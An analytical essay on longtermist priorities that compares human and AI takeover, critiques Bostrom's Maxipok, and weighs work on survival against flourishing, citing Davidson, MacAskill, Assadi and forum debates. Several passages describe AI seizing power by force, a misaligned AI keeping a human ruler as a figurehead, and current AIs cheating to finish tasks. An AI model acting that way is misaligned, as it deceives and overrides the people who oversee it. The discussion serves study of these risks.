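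Davidson thinks this framing is slightly wrong, because seizing power depends less on how good one's long-term goals are than on whether one respects laws and other people's freedom. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to stop it from pursuing them by force. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that it wanted the wrong things. By contrast, the narcissists and psychopaths most drawn to power might torture people for revenge or pleasure, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to do. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

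Davidson recognises that the kindness of current systems may be a poor guide to how future ones will behave, because developers will probably train those mostly on automated tasks, with rewards for working quickly and finishing the job. An AI with drives like these might use much of the future for things that have almost no value to humans. Davidson still expects some of the kindness to remain, so that such an AI would waste a lot but also create a lot of value. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson's argument shows that the answer isn't obvious, but his conclusion is tentative, and much of it depends on how developers train systems that don't exist yet.

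The answer affects which policies are best, and ranking policies by probability of doom can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two policies have the following risks. Each loss column gives the expected fraction of future value lost relative to a world with no takeover.

| Policy | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of human takeover | Chance of any takeover | Loss if AI takeover costs 100% and human takeover 10% | Loss if AI takeover costs 50% and human takeover 100% |
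|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict central control of AI | 10% | 20% | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Many independent developers | 20% | 5% | 25% | 20.5% | 15% |

If "doom" means any permanent takeover, having many independent developers looks safer, regardless of what the takeovers are like. But under the losses in the first column, it is a much worse choice.

The figures of 100% and 10% come from a comment exchange on the announcement of the coups report. Davidson had written that the case for preventing coups was strong even if human takeover was a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that, on those figures, a higher chance of human takeover would be good news for anyone who put the risk of AI takeover above 10%. If human takeovers replaced AI takeovers and peaceful outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, each one would lose 10% of future value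 but have a more than 10% chance of preventing a total loss.

One reply questioned the proportions, arguing that human takeovers might mostly replace outcomes in which nobody would have taken over. On this view, somebody staging a coup has to trust AI systems with enormous power, and if the systems then hand that power back, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The commenter answered that a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler as a figurehead until it no longer needed one. It isn't clear whether that would count as a human or AI takeover, but its value would depend on what the AI eventually did. Some measures avoid the trade-off, such as audits for hidden loyalties, which can also catch misaligned goals.

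### Mediocre values under human control

The largest loss in the five-outcome illustration came from a future without a takeover, in which humanity achieves only 0.3 of the best attainable value. In such a future, humans might share power fairly and live well, but never correct some mistake in how they use the rest of the universe. Forethought's newsletter summarises an argument that this possibility makes it easier to justify giving control to AI systems that pursue the good, since they only have to do better than humans otherwise would. The argument applies only to AI that does pursue the good, so it does not support a takeover by just any AI.

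A future in which humans keep control of AI could be much worse than mediocre if it contains digital minds that are mistreated. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control to them. To keep control, developers may want to confine an AI, watch everything it does and rewrite its goals, all of which would normally be wrong to do to a person. A society that took every precaution against takeover might therefore make mistreatment permanent.

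A society of 10 billion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 10, might be served by a trillion digital workers. On the total view, its value depends heavily on the workers' wellbeing, even if the human population stays exactly the same. If each worker's wellbeing is −1, the society is worth −900 billion, and extinction would have been better. If the workers feel nothing, their wellbeing is 0 and the society is worth 100 billion. If each worker's wellbeing is 1, the society is worth 1,100 billion, and the workers account for more than 90% of that.

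If "doom" means extinction or loss of human control, none of these societies counts as doom, so a probability of doom can't rank them. A broader definition could include the society with suffering workers, but it would then group that society with painless extinction, even though painless extinction is better by 900 billion units.

The people in charge might not be able to tell whether their AI workers were conscious, and some might ignore suffering because doing so was profitable. Christiano warned of the opposite mistake, sympathizing with AI systems that don't deserve it, because companies will be able to build systems that seem more human than humans do. People who doubted that those systems deserved sympathy would look like moral monsters, even if the doubters were right. Giving control of distant galaxies to systems that don't deserve sympathy could lose as much future value as mistreating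 conscious workers would, although it would cause less suffering.

### Divided resources

Several of these outcomes could happen at once in different places. Suppose AI systems with worthless goals control 30% of reachable star systems, humans with mediocre values control 60%, and humans who want whatever is best control 10%. If value is proportional to resources and the three groups achieve 0, 0.3 and 0.95 of what is possible with their shares, the future is worth

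$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.275$$

The expected loss is 72.5%, of which the AI systems' share accounts for 30 percentage points. The humans with mediocre values account for 42.

Trade could recover much of this loss. If the humans with mediocre values cared only about nearby space and gave up the rest of their star systems, the third group would control nearly 70%. The future would then be worth about 0.665, more than double its value without the deal, even though the AI systems would have given up nothing.

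People who agreed on every number in this example could still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. Bensinger's standard would count losing 30% of star systems to AI as one, but a standard that required a near-total loss would not, even before the deal.

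## The assumption that futures are either very good or worthless

People who agree on what a divided future would be worth often don't need to decide whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. The classification matters, however, if they follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, replacing one OK future with a much better one achieves nothing.

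As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, Bostrom later wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many intermediate futures are about equally likely. Bostrom accepted that some changes, such as better values or more cooperation, might improve the future by degrees. MacAskill and Assadi argue that likely futures don't divide so sharply and that following Maxipok can do harm.

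### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which we waste the time or money that x would have used. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take action x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if we take x and avoid catastrophe. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. The action's overall impact is then

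$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Suppose an action raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 0.80 to 0.82 and the value of the future without catastrophe from 0.50 to 0.55. Its existential impact is 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.010, and its trajectory impact is 0.82 × 0.05, or 0.041.

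The formula is exact only if every existential catastrophe is worth zero. If catastrophes differ in value, an action can also help by making one less bad. For example, if misaligned takeover has a 10% chance, raising its value from 0.02 to 0.12 adds 0.01 to the expected value, and neither term of the formula includes that gain.

An action can also have a negative trajectory impact without harming any future. In the earlier example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run, eliminating all risk has an existential impact of about 0.024 and a trajectory impact of about −0.020. The trajectory impact is negative because the rescued futures are worse than those that would have survived anyway, which lowers the average value of surviving futures.

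### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi's main example against Maxipok is a choice about whether to have a strong world government. In it, small terrorist groups have gained access to biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

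If survival without the government is worth 1, the existential impact of creating it is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but under Maxipok we should still create the government because it makes extinction less likely.

The result depends on how large the extinction risk is and how long the government reduces it. If the risk were 10%, the same government would raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.95, and Maxipok would be right. Maxipok would also be right if the government reduced risk for much longer. Suppose each century carries a 1% risk without the government and a 0.01% risk with it. The expected future is then worth about 99 centuries without the government and about 9,500 with it, even after subtracting 5%.

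Maxipok's recommendation also depends on how large a loss counts as existential. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction, so a 5% loss is far too small to count. With the threshold lowered to 5%, Maxipok would correctly rule out the government when the risk of extinction is 1%. But it would also rule out the government when the risk is 10%, even though the government would then raise expected value, because the government would be certain to cause a "catastrophe".

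### What would justify Maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi make Maxipok precise by applying it to the decisions with the highest stakes for the long run. In their version, any action in those decisions that is near-best in overall impact must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean at least 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" at least 88%.

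Suppose we can fund either a safety project or a political reform. The safety project increases expected value by 0.010, all from reducing the risk of catastrophe. The reform increases it by 0.011, of which only 0.002 comes from reducing that risk. The reform is better overall, but its existential impact is 20% of the safety project's. The precise version of Maxipok is therefore false in this situation.

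Dichotomy would rule out such cases. It is the claim that the probability distribution over the value that human-originating life adds to the universe has two sharp peaks, one near zero and one at some high value, with little probability in between. It also requires that nothing we do could move outcomes away from these two peaks.

Maxipok follows if we also assume that we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and that value differs very little within each cluster compared with the gap between the clusters. How small the differences within clusters must be depends on how much we can change that probability. If the most we can do is reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, making every good future 1% better would do more good, even though a 1% difference looks tiny on a graph with two peaks.

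MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that Dichotomy may look implausible at first, since a permanent dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between. They examine three reasons to believe it anyway: that decent civilisations converge on the best path, that value has a low upper bound, and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the others. They find all three inadequate, and add two arguments that would count against Dichotomy even if one of these reasons were sound.

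### Dividing resources among groups

The first argument is that different groups might control different parts of space and use them very differently. Suppose every use of resources other than the best is worth almost nothing by comparison. If groups that pursue the best use control 30% of resources, the future is worth about 0.3, and if they control 31%, about 0.31.

Giving these groups slightly more influence before people settle space could therefore make the future slightly better without preventing an existential catastrophe. The same is true if decent societies converge on the best path but some groups control societies that don't. Individuals might also divide their resources between selfish aims, good moral aims and mistaken ones.

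An upper bound on value isn't enough to make Dichotomy true if some groups use their shares to produce suffering, because the total value could then be anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

Trade could bring some of these divided futures closer to the best one, but not if the groups want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. The argument from division is therefore strongest when many groups have unlimited ambitions.

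One commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* thought dividing resources among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because differences between their territories would average out. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of using its resources in the best way and otherwise achieves nothing. With one group, a surviving civilisation is worth either 0 or 1. With 10,000 equal groups, it is almost always worth between 0.09 and 0.11. Futures would then form two clusters, one at zero for extinction and one near 0.1 for survival.

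Dichotomy still fails if we can change the value of the futures in the upper cluster. For example, the groups might all rely on similar AI advisers or live under the same rules for settling space. If better advice raised each group's chance of using its resources well from 10% to 12%, the value of survival would rise to about 0.12. The commenter expected the average to be hard to influence. If so, it would be better to focus on survival, even though the surviving futures fall far short of the best one.

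### Uncertainty about which view is right

The second argument starts from how little anyone knows about whether societies converge, whether value has an upper bound, and how much better the best uses of resources are. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to Dichotomy and 50% to a view on which the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They then assign at least 40% probability to values between 0.1 and 0.9, so their overall distribution isn't dichotomous.

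We can apply this to the original choice about world government. Suppose that if Dichotomy is true, the government's flaws make no lasting difference, so creating it gains 0.01. If Dichotomy is false, creating it loses 0.04. With credence c in Dichotomy, the expected gain is

$$0.01c - 0.04(1-c)$$

This is positive only if c is above 80%, so someone who thinks Dichotomy is more likely than not could still have good reason to oppose the government.

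MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument is too quick, because the best futures might be much more valuable if Dichotomy is true. In the example, if survival is worth m times as much under Dichotomy, creating the government is better whenever

$$m > \frac{4(1-c)}{c}$$

At 50% credence, survival has to be worth more than 4 times as much, at 20% more than 16 times, and at 1% more than 396 times. A view someone considers unlikely could therefore determine what they should do.

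Whether the stakes are higher under Dichotomy depends on why we might believe it. One suggestion is that people would converge on the best futures if moral realism were true, and that less would be at stake if it were false. MacAskill and Assadi find the second claim hard to assess, but they deny that moral realism implies convergence. Even if moral realism were true, future leaders could avoid moral arguments, or commit their resources in advance so that they couldn't redirect them later.

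If Dichotomy instead rests on an upper bound to value, we have to compare the stakes on different moral views, and philosophers don't agree on how to do this. One method assumes all views assign the same value to the difference between the best possible outcome and an outcome worth zero. Another assumes they assign the same value to some ordinary difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods. None makes the best futures more valuable on a bounded view than on an unbounded one, and some make those futures less valuable on the bounded view.

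The high-stakes reply works better for the view that the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good. If every moral view agrees about the stubbed toe, the best futures are much more valuable on this view than on its rivals. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to more extreme versions. For example, someone might divide their credence as follows:

| How many times better the best uses are than ordinary ones | Credence | Contribution to the expected ratio |
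|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 |
| 10 billion | 0.09% | 9 million |

The least likely view contributes almost all of the expected value, and an even more extreme view could outweigh it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff. They take this as a sign that these methods give too much weight to views with enormous potential gains. Someone willing to rely on expected value even in such cases might accept the result, so the comparison doesn't refute the high-stakes reply.

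The division of resources is a bigger problem for the reply. If the best uses of resources are billions of times better than ordinary ones, preventing extinction is more valuable than we thought, but so is giving a slightly larger share to people who will pursue those uses. Higher stakes multiply both gains, so they give us no reason to work only on existential risk.

### Is there a better rule?

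Another commenter on the forum version objected to calling Maxipok "false". The commenter argued that a rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer, so we should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people could use. The commenter had also argued against applying Maxipok to nearly everything, but doubted that its supporters, including Bostrom, would have accepted the precise version that MacAskill and Assadi attack.

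The choice between a safety project and a political reform refutes the precise version of Maxipok, because the reform is slightly better overall but does little to reduce existential risk. Someone who follows Maxipok will choose the safety project and still achieve 91% of the best possible gain. The example shows that better actions exist, but it doesn't give people a way to find them.

A rule that considers only existential risk could do better in practice if people are bad at predicting other long-run effects. Suppose a reform will either raise or lower expected value by 0.04, and its supporters have a 55% chance of being right that it helps. Its expected gain is only 0.004, less than the 0.010 from a reliable safety project. The supporters would need a 62.5% chance of being right for the reform to match the safety project.

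Effects on existential risk can be hard to predict too. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce the risk, when we may not know whether to slow AI development or continue it so that less careful developers don't build something dangerous first. Maxipok may still be easier for rivals to agree on. A third forum commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent.

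The commenter who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb also suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably make the long-run future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. These lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. We could then follow Maxipok in most decisions, even if some resources end up divided between good and bad uses.

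Whether this version of Maxipok gives the right verdict in the world-government case depends on how the 5% loss comes about. If the government makes every future 5% worse, the loss doesn't count under Maxipok. If it leaves most futures unharmed but creates a 5% chance of a permanent, worthless tyranny, the probability of an OK outcome falls from 99% to 95%, and Maxipok correctly implies that the government should be rejected. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate a loss spread across all future times, but a real authoritarian government might cause both kinds of loss.

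MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges" rather than focusing only on existential risk. They define these as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They also suggest avoiding harmful lock-ins and improving any that do occur. This advice broadens the search for worthwhile projects, but it doesn't determine which one to choose. For example, the world-government decision easily qualifies as a grand challenge, but we still have to compare 0.99 with 0.95 to know what to do.

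Bostrom anticipated this difficulty, warning that we can keep weakening a principle to make it more likely to be correct, until it amounts to "do what is best". *Against Maxipok* is more modest than its title suggests, since it says that reducing existential risk is no less valuable in absolute terms and objects only to focusing on it exclusively. It doesn't compare how well people would do following Maxipok with how well they would do looking for grand challenges.

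### When a binary measure gives the right ranking

Suppose we rank actions by the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which is one minus a P(doom) that covers all such catastrophes. This ranking matches the ranking by expected fraction of value lost if two conditions hold for every pair of available actions:

- The action with the lower probability of catastrophe has the higher expected value.
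- Actions with the same probability of catastrophe have the same expected value.

If every catastrophe is worth zero and K is positive, the first condition has a simple form. When action x makes catastrophe less likely than action y does, the two measures agree only if

$$\frac{K_x}{K_y} > \frac{P_y}{P_x}$$

The gain in the probability of survival must outweigh the proportional fall in the value of survival. The world government fails this test because K_x/K_y (0.95) is less than P_y/P_x (0.99).

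The following illustrative actions show where the rankings agree and where they differ.

| Action | Probability of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Expected value | Rank by probability | Rank by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 4= | 4 |
| Small safety programme | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 3 | 3 |
| Large safety programme | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 2 | 2 |
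| Better institutions | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.440 | 4= | 1 |
| Strict central control | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.386 | 1 | 5 |

Both measures rank the larger safety programme first, the smaller one second and doing nothing last. They agree because neither programme changes the value of survival, which stays at 0.50. Their agreement doesn't require Dichotomy, since 0.50 could be the average of futures spread evenly between 0 and 1. The binary measure ranks options wrongly when they include institutions that improve the future without making catastrophe less likely, or controls that reduce the risk but make survival worth much less.

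Even when a binary measure ranks two actions correctly, it can misstate how much better one is. Suppose the small safety programme also raised the value of survival slightly, from 0.50 to 0.505. It would gain about 0.009 over doing nothing, compared with 0.010 for the large programme. Both measures would still rank the large programme first, but the binary measure would show it as having twice the benefit. If the large programme cost 50% more, it would score higher per dollar on the binary measure, although the small programme would produce more expected value per dollar.

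## What the measure changes in priorities

Knowing how much value we expect to lose to a problem doesn't tell us how much good an extra dollar would do. To estimate that, MacAskill and Trammell use a framework that looks at a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. In Cotton-Barratt's version, the three multiply together:

$$\frac{\text{value gained}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{value gained}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

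The first fraction on the right is scale, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness, since an extra dollar is a bigger proportional increase when few people already work on the problem. Suppose two problems receive the same funding, but one accounts for ten times as much lost value as the other. If the same increase in funding solves 20 times as large a share of the smaller problem, a dollar spent on it does twice as much good.

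### Whether the estimates cancel out

MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing has about 100 times the scale of the problem of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. They write that neglectedness and tractability "approximately cancel out", and conclude that flourishing is at least comparable in priority to survival.

This conclusion is much weaker than the estimates support. If the last two factors cancel, as they do in the middle of their ranges, the factor of 100 for scale remains, so an extra dollar does about 100 times as much good when spent on flourishing. Across the full ranges, the multiple could be anywhere from 10 (100 × 10 ÷ 100) to 1,000 (100 × 100 ÷ 10).

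The table shows how many times as much good a dollar does when spent on flourishing as when spent on survival, including cases where flourishing is even less tractable than they guess. The last two columns use a scale of 12, which comes from averaging the expected gains over their three pairs of estimates.

| How many times less tractable flourishing is | Scale 100, 10 times more neglected | Scale 100, 100 times more neglected | Scale 12, 10 times more neglected | Scale 12, 100 times more neglected |
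|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

With a scale of 12, the two kinds of work can be about equal within the guessed ranges. Someone who doubts the estimate of scale could therefore reasonably conclude that they are in "the same ballpark", but that conclusion doesn't follow from the estimates as stated.

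MacAskill and Trammell trust the tractability estimate least, and they say that if the case for flourishing fails, tractability is probably the reason. The log-odds model from *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* provides a rough check. If equal effort shifts both log-odds equally, the share of the remaining problem it solves is proportional to the current level of survival or flourishing. With survival at 0.8 and flourishing at 0.1, flourishing is 8 times less tractable. Including Moorhouse's uncertainty about whether anyone can change the outcome raises this factor to about 16, near the optimistic end of the guessed range.

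MacAskill and Trammell also argue that extreme differences in tractability are rare. Suppose doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable. They infer that problems on which people can make any progress usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100.

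This argument leaves out the possibility of pushing in the wrong direction. If gains and losses are equally large, an action that is as likely to harm as to help has an expected effect of zero, however big the change it makes. Someone who is right about the direction 55% of the time achieves, on average, a tenth of what they would if they were always right, and someone who is right 50.5% of the time achieves a hundredth. It is usually easier to tell that preventing extinction is an improvement than to tell which laws for digital minds would be improvements, so uncertainty about direction could make flourishing far less tractable than the argument suggests.

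The guess about neglectedness is based on how much people want not to die, while hardly anyone cares as much about distant galaxies being used well. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points is worth over $1 trillion. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect spending on survival to grow as the dangers become clearer.

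MacAskill used the same figure in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Toby Tremlett, the organiser, objected that the $10 million is meant for choosing between much smaller safety measures. Another participant noted that governments spend far more per life on air travel than on preventing disease. These objections weaken the trillion-dollar figure, but the comparison requires only that people care more about their own lives than about distant galaxies.

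Some work on flourishing, such as opposing dictatorship, already gets plenty of attention. Forethought responds in a footnote that we should compare the most promising parts of each problem, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, which few people work on.

### The work it favours

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill sets out possible projects. He warns that he hasn't examined them in depth and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

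One group of projects would delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Major laws and treaties could expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire this way after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. MacAskill says this arrangement helped bring in countries other than the United States. Governments could also try to slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. For instance, they could require safety tests for any AI used to develop other AI.

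The biggest doubt about delay is whether anyone would keep these commitments when breaking them became most tempting. A country that kept going while its rival paused might gain a decisive lead. MacAskill has some hope, because neither American nor Chinese leaders would want the upheaval of an economy that doubles every six months, and each country would probably find out if the other cheated. The argument about detection is more convincing for limits on power stations and chip factories, which are easy to see, than for limits on software, which he expects to be hard to enforce.

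Other projects would spread power more widely. Laws could require AI systems to refuse to help with coups, armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and a group of democracies could build superintelligence together. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so they will have bargaining power while chips limit AI progress. They would need to turn this into a lasting share of control before the leading country no longer needed them, and they might not succeed. Some of MacAskill's aims also conflict. A country with a large lead in AI can slow down without being overtaken, but it can also dominate everyone else more easily.

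MacAskill acknowledges an argument for concentrating decisions. Suppose a good future requires getting all five of five decisions right. If five independent groups each have a 50% chance of deciding correctly, they all succeed about 3% of the time. A single ruler who has a 40% chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, is less likely to get any given decision right but far more likely to bring about a good future. MacAskill still prefers strategies that distribute power, partly because people are bad at identifying responsible leaders and may behave less nobly with power than they expect.

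A third kind of work concerns the values that developers give to AI systems. Much safety research aims to make AI accept correction, or to stop it from doing damage even if it tries. MacAskill wants more work on AI that cares about doing good. People in power will rely on AI advice, and an adviser with good character could push back when they act selfishly. And if AI took over anyway, a system that cared about people might leave Earth to them and do something worthwhile with the rest of space. Ideally, MacAskill wants AI systems to be uncertain about ethics and motivated to find out what is good, because a system with a slightly wrong method of moral reflection might correct it, whereas a system with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them.

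MacAskill thinks companies are unlikely to build AI that acts on its own moral conclusions, so the proposal is most likely to fail for lack of their cooperation. Companies will want models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, and this kind of AI may also be harder to control. The benefit of such AI after a takeover is uncertain too, because a takeover would suggest that its training had failed.

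MacAskill also wants people to start discussing the rights of digital minds before companies and governments get used to owning them. He expects nearly all future beings to be digital and companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights. People have mostly discussed whether AI systems are conscious and how to protect their welfare, but he thinks questions about property and voting are just as urgent. Early rules would plausibly last, because owners would resist giving up something valuable. It is much less clear which rules would keep people from either mistreating AI systems or losing control to them. MacAskill admits he has no good answers, so people who succeeded in changing the rules could still make the future worse.

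The last area is space. MacAskill expects that, by default, whichever country or company first seizes resources there will keep them. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. He suggests adding clauses to new laws or treaties to require international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. Such a clause might pass easily now, while few people care about the subject. But nobody knows whether it would still bind a country that had become able to take those resources, and a clause that passed for lack of interest may be easy to discard once a great deal depends on it.

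The graded measure also gives more weight to disasters that kill billions of people without causing extinction. MacAskill fears that such a disaster would destroy democracies and leave a less trusting and cooperative culture. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone is 0.1%, while the chance of one that kills billions and permanently makes the future 10% worse is 5%. The first risk lowers expected value by about 0.1% and the second by 0.5%. But if society recovered completely within a few centuries, the second pandemic would barely reduce the value of the long-run future, despite the enormous suffering it caused.

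### The grand-challenges criterion

Many of these issues could qualify as grand challenges. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) used the term for developments that raise important and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Its examples included new weapons of mass destruction, races for resources in space, and opportunities to improve collective decision-making. It set no numerical threshold; MacAskill and Assadi later added the 0.1% threshold in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

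The 0.1% is a share of the future's current expected value, not of the value of the best feasible future. If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, expected value is 0.08, so the decisions must change it by at least 0.00008. Raising survival to 80.08% would be enough, and so would raising flourishing to 10.01%. The criterion therefore applies the same threshold to small extinction risks and small permanent improvements.

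An event can pass this test even if no individual has more than a one-in-a-million chance of affecting it, because the threshold applies to all the decisions surrounding it. The test mostly measures scale, one part of the three-part framework, and leaves out how many people already work on a challenge and how much difference more work would make.

### The case for survival first

Work on flourishing may take too long to help. AI safety and AI governance took many years to become established fields, and superintelligence could arrive before digital minds or space law become comparable ones. MacAskill and Trammell say that work in such neglected areas looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. They wrote that in August 2025, so people who haven't moved their forecasts later since then now have over a year less to prepare.

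MacAskill and Trammell reply that people can begin with smaller versions of the later problems. Rules for asteroid mining, for example, might set precedents for distant galaxies, just as safety researchers practise on current AI systems in the hope that their methods will work on superintelligent ones. MacAskill and Trammell also remember when AI takeover seemed impossible to work on, and there was almost nowhere to donate money or find a job. That history is encouraging, but they know this field because it succeeded, and its progress took years.

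Future AI systems may also do the same work better. Decisions about distant galaxies will probably come after AI has taken over much of the research, so people's early ideas could prove irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell accept that the value of early work should often be heavily discounted for this reason, but say that even a 90% discount can leave a very high expected value. A 90% discount would lower the advantage of flourishing from 10–1,000 times to 1–100 times, unless their guess about tractability already includes it. The discount should be smaller for decisions that people will make before AI can help, and for work that leads them to ask AI for help sooner. MacAskill suggests that large donors prepare to fund strategic research by AI systems as soon as those systems are good enough.

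People also disagree about what a better future would be. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Tyler John suggested that attempts to change the long-run future are mostly power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called "cynical and oversimplified". On this view, work on flourishing is less neglected than it looks, because powerful people already compete for the same influence. John thought this favoured changes that wouldn't redistribute power until far in the future, since few people compete for power that far off. Rules about distant galaxies might qualify, but preventing coups wouldn't.

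Nobody can flourish without surviving, so securing survival first and leaving the rest to later generations makes sense if they will still be free to improve things. If they would raise flourishing from 0.1 to 0.5 without our help, survival is worth five times as much as MacAskill's main illustration implies, and our own work on flourishing might add little. But the AI systems that threaten survival might also let somebody make a constitution permanent, in which case waiting would lose the opportunity to improve it.

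People who work for a permanent change may only make it happen sooner. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Hutchinson's post, gave the example of the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasted forever, extra campaigning might only have brought it forward by perhaps 3 to 10 years, because others would eventually have won it. To claim a long-run benefit, people working on flourishing need to show that a bad outcome would otherwise have become permanent.

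### The 2025 debate

The EA Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether, for an additional unit of effort, "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" than to increase "the value of futures where we survive". They placed their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could attach their reasons (Tremlett, *Announcing*, 2025). The accompanying *Discussion Thread* showed each commenter's first vote, and their latest vote if they had changed their mind.

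The votes are hard to interpret because people disagreed about what counted as extinction, so two people could vote at opposite ends of the line while agreeing about what AI was likely to do. The debate's definition of "our" covered all intelligent life that originated on Earth. In the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of its extinction this century at much less than 1%, reasoning that AI systems would almost certainly survive any catastrophe they caused. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a strictly enforced global moratorium. He expected AI to wipe out the biosphere and doubted that the AI systems left behind would count as life or matter morally. Tremlett said he hadn't intended to count a world of unconscious AI systems as survival.

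The strongest argument for agreeing with the statement came from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. He worried that, unless something locked them in, improvements to values and institutions were far more likely than survival to fade over time. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave a model, so which of them a reader agrees with will depend mostly on the reader's view of AI-enforced institutions.

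A participant, OscarD, pointed out for the other side that fewer people will work on long-run values than on preventing extinction. He recognised that a broad coalition also makes extinction easier to prevent. MacAskill judged that neglectedness mattered more than tractability, but by August, in the supplement with Trammell, he said only that the two roughly cancelled. Another participant, David Moss, suggested that the breadth of support might depend on the project, since promoting democracy could be more popular than reducing risk from AI. His group's initial research didn't suggest that it was, however.

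During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, one contributor noticed that people kept asking what they could do to make the future better. Another user, jackva, thought the debate had little practical use because few projects predictably help only to prevent extinction or only to improve the future. He also worried that arguing about it in public would alienate potential allies. His first point is right about many AI policies. Hutchinson notes that slowing AI development and protecting whistleblowers could reduce the risks of both extinction and tyranny. But his point is less convincing for someone choosing between working on pandemic defences and working on space law.

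### The shift away from extinction

In May 2026, Hutchinson wrote that longtermists had become much less focused on extinction than a decade earlier, and much more concerned with threats such as extreme concentration of power. She thought progress on alignment helped justify the change, along with the pace of AI progress and the state of American government. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals. Current systems can often work out what people want from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, their goals tend to be understandable, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more person may make less difference.

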